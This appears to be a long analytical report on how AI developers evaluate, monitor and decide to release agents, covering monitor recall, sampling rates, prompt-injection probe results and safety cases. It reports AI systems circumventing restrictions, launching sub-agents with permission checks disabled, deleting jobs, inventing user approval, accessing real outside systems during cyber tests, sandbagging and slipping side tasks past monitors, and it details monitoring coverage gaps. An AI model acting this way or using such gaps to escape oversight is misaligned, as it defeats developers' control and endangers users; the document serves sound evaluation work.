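OpenAI recognized GPT-4o's flattery only after everyone had the update. A staged release lets a team look for such problems while few people have the new version. The team still has to find the failures among thousands of ordinary tasks, and its production monitors usually miss some.

### Releasing in stages

A typical staged release begins with the developer's own staff, moves to a small share of users, and ends with everyone. Suppose a new version of the customer records agent wrongly deletes data in four of every 10,000 tasks, and customers give the agent 100,000 tasks a day. If everyone gets the new version at once, about 280 customers will lose data in the first week. If 1% of tasks go to the new version, about three will that week, and the team has a 94% chance of at least one deletion to learn from.

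A small trial is much less likely to catch very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks has a 0.7% chance of appearing in that week, but after full release it would happen about every ten days. The team therefore has to keep monitoring after the last stage.

Before each stage, the team should write down how long it will last, what would pause it, and what would send users back to the old version. One confirmed deletion could be enough for a pause. A few badly formatted dates will occur in any version, so they should cause a pause only above a set rate. The team should also decide how often to check, because if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, daily checks for two weeks have a 51% chance of at least one.

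Limits like these are easy to relax when they would delay a launch. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects AI companies to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. thezvi accepts that rules nobody can relax would have to be lax from the start, but wants a much higher bar for changing rules, especially when an event is pending. Companies could set that bar by requiring approval from someone with no stake in the launch date.

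Internal use is risky because a developer's staff may give agents access to very sensitive systems. Anthropic doesn't plan to release a model called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic reviewed the model before using it internally and at first allowed it only in places with better controls. thezvi welcomes this but points out that the review was short, consisted mostly of discussions, and relied on evidence from earlier versions of the model. If internal use is the most dangerous stage, the main review should probably come before it.

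The strength of the evidence also depends on how much staff have used the model. Anthropic acknowledges that its evidence about Mythos 5.1 in September was somewhat weaker than its evidence about Mythos 5 in August, because staff had used the newer model less.

### From flags to a true count

A monitor flags suspicious activity, and people check some of the flags. The team ends up with a number of confirmed cases, which is too low if the monitor missed any. Recall, another name for sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the monitor catches, so

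true cases ≈ confirmed cases / recall

If people confirm 12 wrongful deletions and recall is 60%, the best estimate is 20 deletions, eight of which nobody has found.

A team can estimate recall by having people label a random sample of tasks and counting how many of the bad ones the monitor flagged. This takes too much reading when failures are rare. At four deletions per 10,000 tasks, people would have to read about 125,000 tasks to find 50. The team can instead write transcripts that contain the failure and plant them, as it can for human readers. If the monitor flags 30 of 50 planted cases, estimated recall is 60%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 72%. The 12 confirmed deletions would then imply between 17 and 26 actual deletions, and allowing for chance variation in the 12 would widen that range.

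OpenAI and Anthropic both plant cases to test their monitors, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organization GovAI. GovAI warns that the results are informative only if the planted cases resemble real ones. OpenAI also reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI considers this weak evidence, because employees may notice only obvious cases.

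The team needs to know the recall of the whole process, including the filters and people that follow the first flag. GovAI criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag planted cases but not how many of those cases reach a person. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report partly fills this gap. According to thezvi, a second-stage filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives.

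These losses compound. Suppose a monitor checks 25% of traffic and flags 90% of the bad cases in it. If the filter passes 40% of those to reviewers, who recognize 80% of them, reviewers confirm only 7.2% of all bad cases. There are then about 14 bad cases for every one confirmed.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, lists how much of Anthropic's internal traffic the company was monitoring. A completion is a single model response, and extended thinking is the model's written reasoning.

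| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from common agent software | All |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Potentially consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Researchers then read about 50 of the most concerning records each week. Each case found in the 0.2% sample represents about 500 cases, and the team then divides by recall to account for missed cases.

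Some use wasn't monitored at all. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging this employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

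### What a finding of none is worth

During internal use, Fable 5.1 got around restrictions in under 0.01% of monitored completions, and in under 0.001% it planned to launch other agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. It thinks Fable 5.1 probably gets around restrictions less often than Mythos 5.

The rates look low partly because they are measured per completion, and an agent can produce a completion at every step of a task. At 0.01% per completion, up to 2% of 200-step tasks would include a circumvention. If the monitor caught only half of all circumventions, the true figure could be twice as high.

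Recall matters even more when a monitor finds nothing. With no cases in n completions, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the true rate of about

3 / (n × recall)

For a million completions, the bound is three per million if recall is 100% and 30 per million if it is 10%. If the monitor can't detect the behavior, there is no bound. Anthropic's account of the pilot monitoring gives neither the number of completions nor the recall, so readers can't calculate the bound. The result is still fair evidence against frequent and obvious misconduct, because the same monitoring caught the model inventing a user's approval. It is much weaker evidence about a model that tries to avoid detection.

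Monitoring may be worth very little for detecting sandbagging, given how poorly the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring did with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's monitor may do better, but a team shouldn't assume so without testing it on planted cases of sandbagging.

Anthropic reports a related test called LinuxArena, in which a model tries to complete a forbidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts without extended thinking and 13.9% with it, against a monitor based on Opus 4.8. The older Mythos Preview succeeded in 15% against the weaker monitor Anthropic used at the time. Anthropic concludes that the newer model isn't significantly better at undermining its oversight. The monitor didn't necessarily catch all the other attempts, because the model may have failed at some of the tasks.

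GovAI wants developers to publish the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of planted attacks that reach a person, the share of those that the person escalates, and the time between an attack and its detection. These figures would help outsiders judge how reassuring a clean result is.

### The configuration that people get

When its classifiers trigger, Fable 5.1 usually falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology, which makes the product less useful to an attacker. Anthropic found that the classifiers triggered consistently on tests of cybersecurity skills, so Fable 5.1 scores almost the same as Opus 4.8 on those tests. But the older model may also be easier to attack.

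In the coding test with Gray Swan's stronger attacker, every successful prompt injection was against Opus 4.8, which received about 64% of requests. Since 56.87% of all attempts succeeded, attacks on Opus 4.8 worked roughly 89% of the time. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

The browser test had a similar pattern. Without added safeguards, about 16% of attempts involved a fallback, and these accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. An attack was therefore about 14 times as likely to succeed after a fallback. The older models may not explain the whole difference, because the scenarios that trigger a fallback may also be easier to attack.

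On a broader Gray Swan benchmark, fallbacks made no detectable difference to how often attacks succeeded. About 23% of runs fell back to an older model, and attacks succeeded in 0.06% of those runs and 0.07% of the others. The effect of a fallback evidently depends on the task and the attacker, so evaluators can't determine how vulnerable the product is by testing the new model alone.

A team should still test the model without its safeguards, as Anthropic did for cybersecurity skills. Those results indicate what vetted users of Mythos 5.1 can do and what an attacker might gain by getting past the classifiers on Fable 5.1.

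### Probes as live safeguards

Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguard begins with a probe that reads Claude's activations on all traffic. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, which uses the probe's verdict and its own to determine whether to block them. The second model can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses, because it receives only the exchanges the probe flags. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for flagging.

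Anthropic also uses prompt-injection probes, which inspect the results of tools before the model acts on them. With Gray Swan's stronger attacker in the 40 coding scenarios, Anthropic reports these results for models using extended thinking:

| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios breached without probes | Scenarios breached with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
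| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 | 36 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 | 39 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 | 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 | 35 |

The probes stopped 77% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1, but only 19% of those against Sonnet 5, so a team can't assume a probe will protect a new model as well as it protected another. Despite the probes, a persistent attacker still got through in nearly every scenario. The probes are most useful where repeated attempts are likely to attract attention.

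In the computer-use test, the probes didn't change the success rate against Fable 5.1, but that rate was already too low to measure an improvement. OpenAI is still investigating activation monitoring, and its card for GPT-6 Astra includes no comparable figures.

Live safeguards protect people only while they are on. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models used them without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The Next Web covered the roughly 133 million affected exchanges in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged.

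Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. It still raised its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". A planted request sent through each route every day would probably have exposed the gap much sooner.

### The incidents of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk from Mythos Preview "very low". On July 30, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions in tests where it had deliberately given models internet access. Ten of its 122 runs included actions against real targets, according to ai.rud.is, and Mythos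 5 took most of those actions.

In August, Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating to "low", and kept that rating in September for Mythos 5.1. The incidents show that Anthropic's checks could miss such behavior, but not how often ordinary users would face it, because the models in these tests were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect public versions.

Anthropic's monitoring didn't catch the incidents as they happened. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar points out that the earliest one known at the time went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. ai.rud.is says that the incidents all fell within traffic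 that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, even a perfect monitor would check only one in every 500 completions.

The review also missed an incident. It covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out another group with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, first picking out 9.2 million with signs of internet access and then having Claude review those. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also already knew about the four, so they were a weaker test than incidents the scan's designers had never seen.

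Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't found misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. In a simulation Anthropic built afterwards, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so their rate in a real situation could be quite different.

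Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it attributed them mostly to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It then reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Readings of the model's internals weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic now attributes the model's behavior to recklessness and biased reasoning, and regrets relying on what the model said it believed. The reruns are stronger evidence than the internal readings because they measured what the model did when the facts changed.

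Anthropic tested new offline monitors on the three main incidents. They caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated, as the model had. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can therefore repeat the model's mistakes, so it would be sensible to also run one that sees only the actions.

The safeguards on public products did better. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers that check an agent's actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. With only three incidents, the second safeguard's true recall could be anywhere from about 21% to 94%.

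After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It resumed them with stricter rules, including continuous monitoring and written limits on what the model may access. For its own tests, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

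Anthropic says it raised the risk rating because it had become less certain, and that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web attributes the change to uncertainty, not new evidence. But part of Anthropic's argument was that its monitoring would catch serious misconduct, and the incidents are evidence against that. thezvi raises the same objection and leans toward "medium", but notes that these labels don't seem to have strict definitions. The increase was justified, though without strict definitions it is hard to say whether one step was enough.

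### Monitoring after approval in medicine

Medicine has much more experience of approving products, but approval documents often include no plan for checking them afterwards. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only 62 of them (9.0%) had documents that included a prospective post-market study, which is planned in advance to follow a product in real use. Some manufacturers may monitor their devices without describing a study in these documents.

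Konrad and colleagues rate medicine highly for approving devices for specific uses but poorly for monitoring. They rate driverless cars higher on monitoring because US rules require companies to report certain crashes. These reports give regulators the number of crashes, but regulators also need the distance driven to calculate a crash rate.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor use more easily than most device makers can, but only if it keeps the data. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks look harmless until someone compares many requests. Anthropic says it has caught several attacks this way. Some customers now have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, and ai.rud.is expects heavily regulated ones to start leaving. If they do, Anthropic will have less evidence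 about how its models behave in some settings where failures could do the most harm.

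## How is the evidence weighed into one decision?

A team may have a monitor that finds almost nothing, a high rubric score, a few alarming transcripts and a doubtful reading from the model's internals, and it has to turn all of this into one release decision. It could calculate a weighted score, set vetoes, update a probability, or write a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Any of these methods can go badly wrong when results that look separate share a weakness, such as reliance on the same judge model.

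### Weighted scores and vetoes

A weighted score multiplies each result by a weight for its importance and adds up the products. No test can establish which weights are right, so the team has to choose them. Suppose it gives answer quality a weight of 40%, avoidance of severe failures 30%, internals evidence 20% and monitoring 10%. One agent scores 98 out of 100 for quality, 60 for avoiding severe failures and 95 for the other two, for a total of 85.7. Another agent scores 85 on everything and comes second, although it is much better at avoiding severe failures. If the team swaps the weights for quality and severe failures, the first agent's total falls to 81.9 and the order reverses.

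The scores may not be comparable either. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that developers use different judges, attack methods and numbers of attempts. A weighted score is still a reasonable way to choose between versions that are all safe enough to release, but it is a poor way to decide whether a version is safe enough, because one that deletes data can still get a good total score by writing well.

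A veto prevents that trade-off, but an agent with a rare failure can easily pass one if the test is small. It would be better to require that the upper bound on the deletion rate fall below a stated limit, because an agent can't meet that requirement with a small test. Vetoes also produce false alarms, and each added veto makes one more likely, as with metrics.

A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it assumed the model could and applied the matching safeguards. In April, Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its large increase in capabilities, and had given it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

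Another result from September was less clear. In a test of its ability to run online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sound, but a team should write down before a test what it will do if the result is inconclusive.

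### Updating a probability

Bayesian updating starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new result. The ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent has a serious hidden flaw, which is odds of 1 to 9. The agent then passes a behavioral audit, a review of its internals and a month of monitoring. If a flawed agent is a third as likely as a sound one to pass each check, the new odds are

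1/9 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/243

The chance of a flaw has fallen to about 0.4%. This method improves on scores and vetoes because it accounts for how informative each result is. If a flawed agent is as likely to pass a check as a sound one, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the estimated chance of a flaw.

The ratios are hard to estimate. A team can estimate a monitor's ratio from planted cases, but nobody knows how often a review of internals would miss a real hidden motive in a new model. The ratio for that review is therefore mostly a guess, so the final figure of 0.4% is much less precise than it looks.

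Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the checks make independent mistakes. If the same judge model graded all three and can't detect this flaw, the second and third passes add no evidence. The odds are then 1/27 and the chance of a flaw is 3.6%, almost nine times as high. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) calls this kind of failure quiet because the calculation still produces a reassuring number, without any sign that the assumption is false.

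### When checks share a weakness

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for how often two checks both miss a failure. If one misses a share a of failures, the other misses a share b, and the correlation between their misses is r, then

share that both miss = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of severe failures, and r is the correlation between their misses. Together they miss 4% if r is 0, 12% if r is 0.5, and 20% if r is 1, because then the second check catches nothing the first one missed.

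A team that doesn't know r can still bound the share of failures that both checks miss. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, never assumes without evidence that checks are independent. It uses the standard result that two checks can't both miss more failures than the better check misses alone. In this example, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, so a cautious team would plan for 20%.

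Planted failures can narrow that range. If the team plants 100 failures and each check misses 20, about four would get past both checks if the checks were independent. If 15 get past both, the correlation is about 0.7 and the second check adds little.

Judges from different developers can make similar errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so by the same arithmetic as for repeated attempts on one scenario, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

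When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges and using another established method, but neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. People often disagree about such sentences, so the judges might have done better on questions with clearer answers. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

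Adding more checks of the same kind can't remove a blind spot that they share. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, checks that share a component all miss certain failures, but their other misses are independent. Suppose the shared blind spot covers 10% of failures and each check misses 20% of the rest. One check then misses 28% of all failures, two miss 13.6%, and five still miss just over 10%. Pairing the first check with an unrelated one that misses 30% would leave only 8.4% undetected. The unrelated check is slightly worse on its own but helps more than four more checks of the first kind. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same argument about safety techniques in general, and recommends that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail in different ways over more reliable ones that fail together.

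Even this calculation is optimistic, because checks with nothing in common can still fail on the same hard cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than independence would predict. They also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This estimate is less certain because it depends on assumed values, including that 90% of the misses by an auditor from the same model family have a shared cause.

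A shared set of scenarios can cause the same problem as a shared judge. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) warns that different models can fail together if they all receive the same faulty evidence. If none of a team's scenarios gives the agent a reason to invent a customer's approval, rubric scores, human reviewers and an NLA could all give it a clean result on that behavior.

The risk is greatest when one model does several jobs. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) points out that if the same model writes the specification, generates the examples and judges them, every favorable result can reflect the same misunderstanding. Anthropic's September assessment has this risk because Claude models did much of the work in the behavioral audit, the search of the internals and the review of the draft. A reader shouldn't count these as separate reassurances. Gray Swan's attack tests probably add more, because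 an outside firm designed the attacks.

### A structured argument, and a review of one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into true-or-false claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

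For the customer records agent, the main claim might be that customers will permanently lose data less than once a year. That claim could rest on three narrower ones: that the agent rarely attempts a wrongful deletion, that an approval check stops most attempts, and that backups can restore the data when an attempt gets through. The team then has to support each claim and explain why its tests resemble real use. The method's main strength is that it requires this explanation, whereas a team can calculate a weighted score without one.

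It is harder to argue that an AI system is safe than that an aircraft is. Engineers design an aircraft's parts to a specification, but developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it. There may be no correct answer to test against, so the developer argues that the new system is no riskier than an old one that nobody certified. If a company builds on another firm's model, that model may also change without notice.

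In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. To do so, the model would need both stealth on par with the best humans and a basic awareness of its situation, and DeepMind's tests suggested that it had neither. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe an outside review of this safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people spent about four person-months on the review, with limited input from DeepMind.

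The tests were moderately good evidence that Gemini didn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks or find and remove the restrictions those tasks imposed. They were only weak evidence that it lacked the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use, where it might have tools, memory and information that it didn't have in the tests.

Part of the problem was that the tests overlapped. In nine of the 11 awareness tests, the model had to infer that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. They thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others were weak evidence against it. In one of the tests that counted against the claim, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

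The argument was also vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests. It needed Gemini to lack only one of the two abilities, so a mistake about stealth wouldn't matter if the awareness tests were right. But sandbagging could lower the scores on both sets of tests. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but Barrett and colleagues found no argument in the case for ruling it out.

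The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million. Neither incident involved concealment. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the idea that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

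The reviewers considered likelihood ratios but didn't report any, because the values would have been highly subjective, the tests weren't independent, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right things. Labels such as "moderate" and "weak" are more honest here, but a decision-maker can't tell from them how much support is enough. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, which helps offset a developer's bias but may have made them harsher than a neutral reader would be. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on Gemini's release, so their verdict applies to the safety case and not necessarily to the release decision.

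DeepMind's case included no evidence from inside the model, which the reviewers counted against it. A behavioral test can't distinguish a model that is unaware of its situation from one that is aware but doesn't act on it.

### Should internals evidence decide?

Konrad and colleagues consider internals evidence useful but argue against letting it decide whether a system is released. They compare AI systems to surgeons. Society lets surgeons operate without knowing how their brains reach each decision, and relies on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw permission. In their view, understanding how a system works is unnecessary if people can check its outputs independently, and insufficient if nobody monitors the system after release.

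They propose six requirements for each use of a system:

- Real use stays within the approved domain.
- Someone can check the outputs by a suitable method.
- Monitoring would detect failures and changes in performance.
- A named party is responsible.
- Affected people can get reasons and appeal.
- The deployer has written triggers and procedures for restricting or withdrawing the system.

If any of the six requirements is unmet, the others can't make up for it. Meeting all six only allows the responsible institution to consider deployment.

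This rule is very strict. Konrad and colleagues rated existing regimes in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice, and every one received the lowest rating on at least one requirement. They say that most approved medical AI devices lack planned monitoring, which would block authorization under their rule. That would push manufacturers to add monitoring, but patients would lose any benefit from the blocked devices in the meantime, and the rule doesn't account for that loss.

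The comparison with surgeons is imperfect because copies of a model share the same weights, so a single flaw can affect millions of conversations at once. An exam is also weaker evidence about a model that can recognize exams and behave differently in them.

Konrad and colleagues make an exception for deceptive goals, accepting that internals are plausibly the most direct evidence of them, and necessary where no other signal is reliable. But such evidence isn't explicitly part of any of their six requirements, so a deceptive model that behaved well whenever anyone checked might satisfy them all. They answer that understanding a model doesn't imply being able to control it, citing the clinical 53-point gap, but much of that gap came from how the researchers graded the answers. Even a real gap wouldn't settle the matter, because a team that detects a deceptive goal can refuse to release the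 model without knowing how to correct it.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that internals should have a larger role. Two models can get the same score even if one reasons soundly and the other uses a shortcut that will fail in new conditions. With a good explanation of how each model works, evaluators could find the shortcut before it causes a visible error and predict which inputs will cause problems. Their main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine noun. The translation is valid, but the model may have chosen it because it associates doctors with men.

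The example also shows how much these explanations depend on behavioral tests. Suppose a neuron is active during the translation, and every doctor in the training data is a man. The neuron could represent doctors or men. Looking inside the model suggests what to test, but researchers still need examples outside that data to find out which it represents.

Their historical example supports the same conclusion. Models once scored well on tests of whether one sentence followed from another, even when they saw only one of the two sentences. Researchers discovered this shortcut by experimenting with the inputs, which is evidence that behavioral tests can also find hidden faults if someone happens to think of the right test. Lee, Liu and colleagues hope that internals could reveal such faults without relying on that luck.

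They want claims about internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, but acknowledge that none of the four families of methods they rate meets all three standards. SAEs fail on reproducibility. In one case, a feature for refusal that researchers had found in chat data didn't work on ordinary web text. The argument therefore supports improving these methods more than relying on them in a release decision now.

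Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, suggest a more practical standard, which is to judge research on internals by whether it leads to better decisions outside the field and to compare it with simpler methods such as changing the prompt. They acknowledge that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence of an advantage. Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez worked on both this paper and *Rigorous Interpretation*, so the papers aren't fully independent support for using internals.

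On current evidence, a clean internals result shouldn't clear a system for release, because the methods miss too much. A worrying result can reasonably delay or restrict a release, especially if steering reproduces the effect. Internals matter most for problems that are hard to detect from behavior, such as sandbagging. If a team has no reliable evidence from either internals or behavior in such a case, the safest response is to limit what the system can access, so that a hidden flaw can do less damage.

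### An invented release decision

In this invented example, a company expects the agent that manages its customers' accounts to run 200,000 sessions a month. Its main concern is unauthorized changes, such as moving a customer to a different plan without approval. Staff can reverse these, but each costs an average of $2,000 in repairs and compensation. The company will also veto the release if the agent fails severely, by making a change that staff can't reverse, harming many customers at once or concealing what it did.

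The agent makes no unauthorized changes in 3,000 tests. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 200 unauthorized changes a month, at a cost of $400,000. This assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real sessions. If the team had tried 300 scenarios ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same scenario, the upper limit would be about 1,100 a month.

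The team next suppresses the agent's awareness of being tested in 500 especially tempting scenarios. The agent makes two unauthorized changes, compared with none in 500 runs with control steering. If suppressing awareness had no effect, two changes would both occur in the runs with suppressed awareness 25% of the time (a one-sided p-value of 0.25). Even if the suppression caused both changes, this split would be only four times as likely as by chance. A team that initially put the probability that the agent was hiding misbehavior at 10% should therefore raise it to at most 31%.

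Adding the 3,000 ordinary tests to the control group would reduce the p-value to about 0.016. But those tests used other scenarios and no steering, so the difference could come from harder scenarios or from damage caused by the steering. The fair comparison is with the control steering, and it provides weak evidence, enough to justify a pilot but not a refusal. A veto on any unauthorized change in testing would have ended the project over a result that could easily be chance, while a weighted score would barely have changed.

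The company runs a pilot of 20,000 real sessions in which every account change needs separate approval. A monitor flags attempted unauthorized changes, including those blocked at the approval step, and human reviewers confirm three attempts. With 80% recall, that implies about 38 attempts a month at full volume. With only three cases, the true number could be from 8 to 110, even if the recall figure is exactly right. This result is consistent with the earlier tests, since an agent with this estimated rate would pass all 3,000 of them 57% of the time.

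The recall figure may be wrong if the monitor uses the same judge model as the tests. A judge that accepts approvals the agent has made up would miss those cases in both the tests and the monitor, and the team might not have thought to plant any cases of this kind. A program that compares each account change with the company's record of approvals would be a better second check than another judge model.

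At full volume, the approval step would cost $30,000 a month. It stops 90% of attempts, saving an average of $1,800 per attempt, so it pays for itself above about 17 attempts a month. At the estimated 38 attempts, the company gains about $37,500 a month by keeping the step. If the true number is 8, the company loses about $16,000 a month, and if it is 110, the company gains $168,000.

The company should therefore keep the approval step and extend the pilot. If there were only 17 attempts a month, the pilot would still have produced three or more confirmed cases about 15% of the time. Three attempts are also too few to show that the step stops 90% of attempts, and the people who give approvals may become less careful when they have ten times as many to check.

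Several results could change this choice:

| New result | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Nine more confirmed attempts in 60,000 further sessions, with the step still stopping about 90% | Release to everyone with the step. The estimate is still 38 a month, but the range is now 19 to 66, all above 17. |
| No more confirmed attempts in about 112,000 further sessions | Drop the step, because even the top of the range is now below 17. |
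| An average cost of less than about $890 per unauthorized change | Drop the step if the estimate is still 38 a month. |
| The step stops fewer than 40% of attempts | Replace it, because it no longer pays for itself at 38 a month. |
| One severe failure | Stop the pilot, whatever the average cost. |

A larger steering experiment would probably not change the choice. If the agent made 20 unauthorized changes in 5,000 runs with awareness suppressed and none in 5,000 control runs, the company would have good reason to distrust its original tests. But the estimate of 38 would still be valid because it comes from real sessions. The steering result would matter more if the company planned to give the agent new permissions, because it would then have to rely on tests again. Even the first steering result contributed little by Orgad and colleagues' standard, because the possibility of 200 unauthorized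 changes a month was already enough to justify a pilot.

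## How should uncertainty and its effect on the decision be reported?

A release report records a release decision and the evidence behind it. Many of its readers, such as managers and regulators, took no part in the testing. They need to work out how wrong the results could be and whether an error of that size would have changed the decision, but published reports rarely give them enough information to do either.

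### What belongs in the report

A useful release report has ten parts:

| Part | What to write |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The exact model version, system prompt, tools, classifiers, fallbacks and sampling settings, and any difference from what users will get |
| Claim | A statement that could turn out to be false, with the use and volume it covers |
| Estimate | The measured rate, its interval and the number of independent cases |
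| What the interval omits | Other sources of error, such as a judge's mistakes or unrealistic scenarios |
| Internals findings | The method, the control, the model snapshot and how strong the evidence is |
| Severe cases | A description of each one, however low the rate |
| Dissent | Who disagreed and why |
| Decision | What the team will release, to whom, and which evidence decided it |
| Conditions | The safeguards and limits that have to stay in place |
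| Triggers | Results that would reverse the decision, and changes that would make the report out of date |

The claim is the easiest part of the report to overstate. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which deals with models that recognize tests, recommends documenting both the original claim and a restricted one that the evidence can support. For the agent that manages customers' accounts, "makes no unauthorized changes" might become "made no unauthorized changes in 3,000 simulated sessions, some of which it may have recognized as tests". Reporting both lets readers see how much the claim was narrowed.

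Verdicts need more options than pass and fail. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, uses four: pass, refuted, inconclusive and not evaluated. An inconclusive verdict comes with a reason, either an incomplete audit or statistical uncertainty. The reason matters because more samples can reduce statistical uncertainty but won't complete an incomplete audit. "Not evaluated" is useful because readers may otherwise assume the system passed any test the report doesn't mention.

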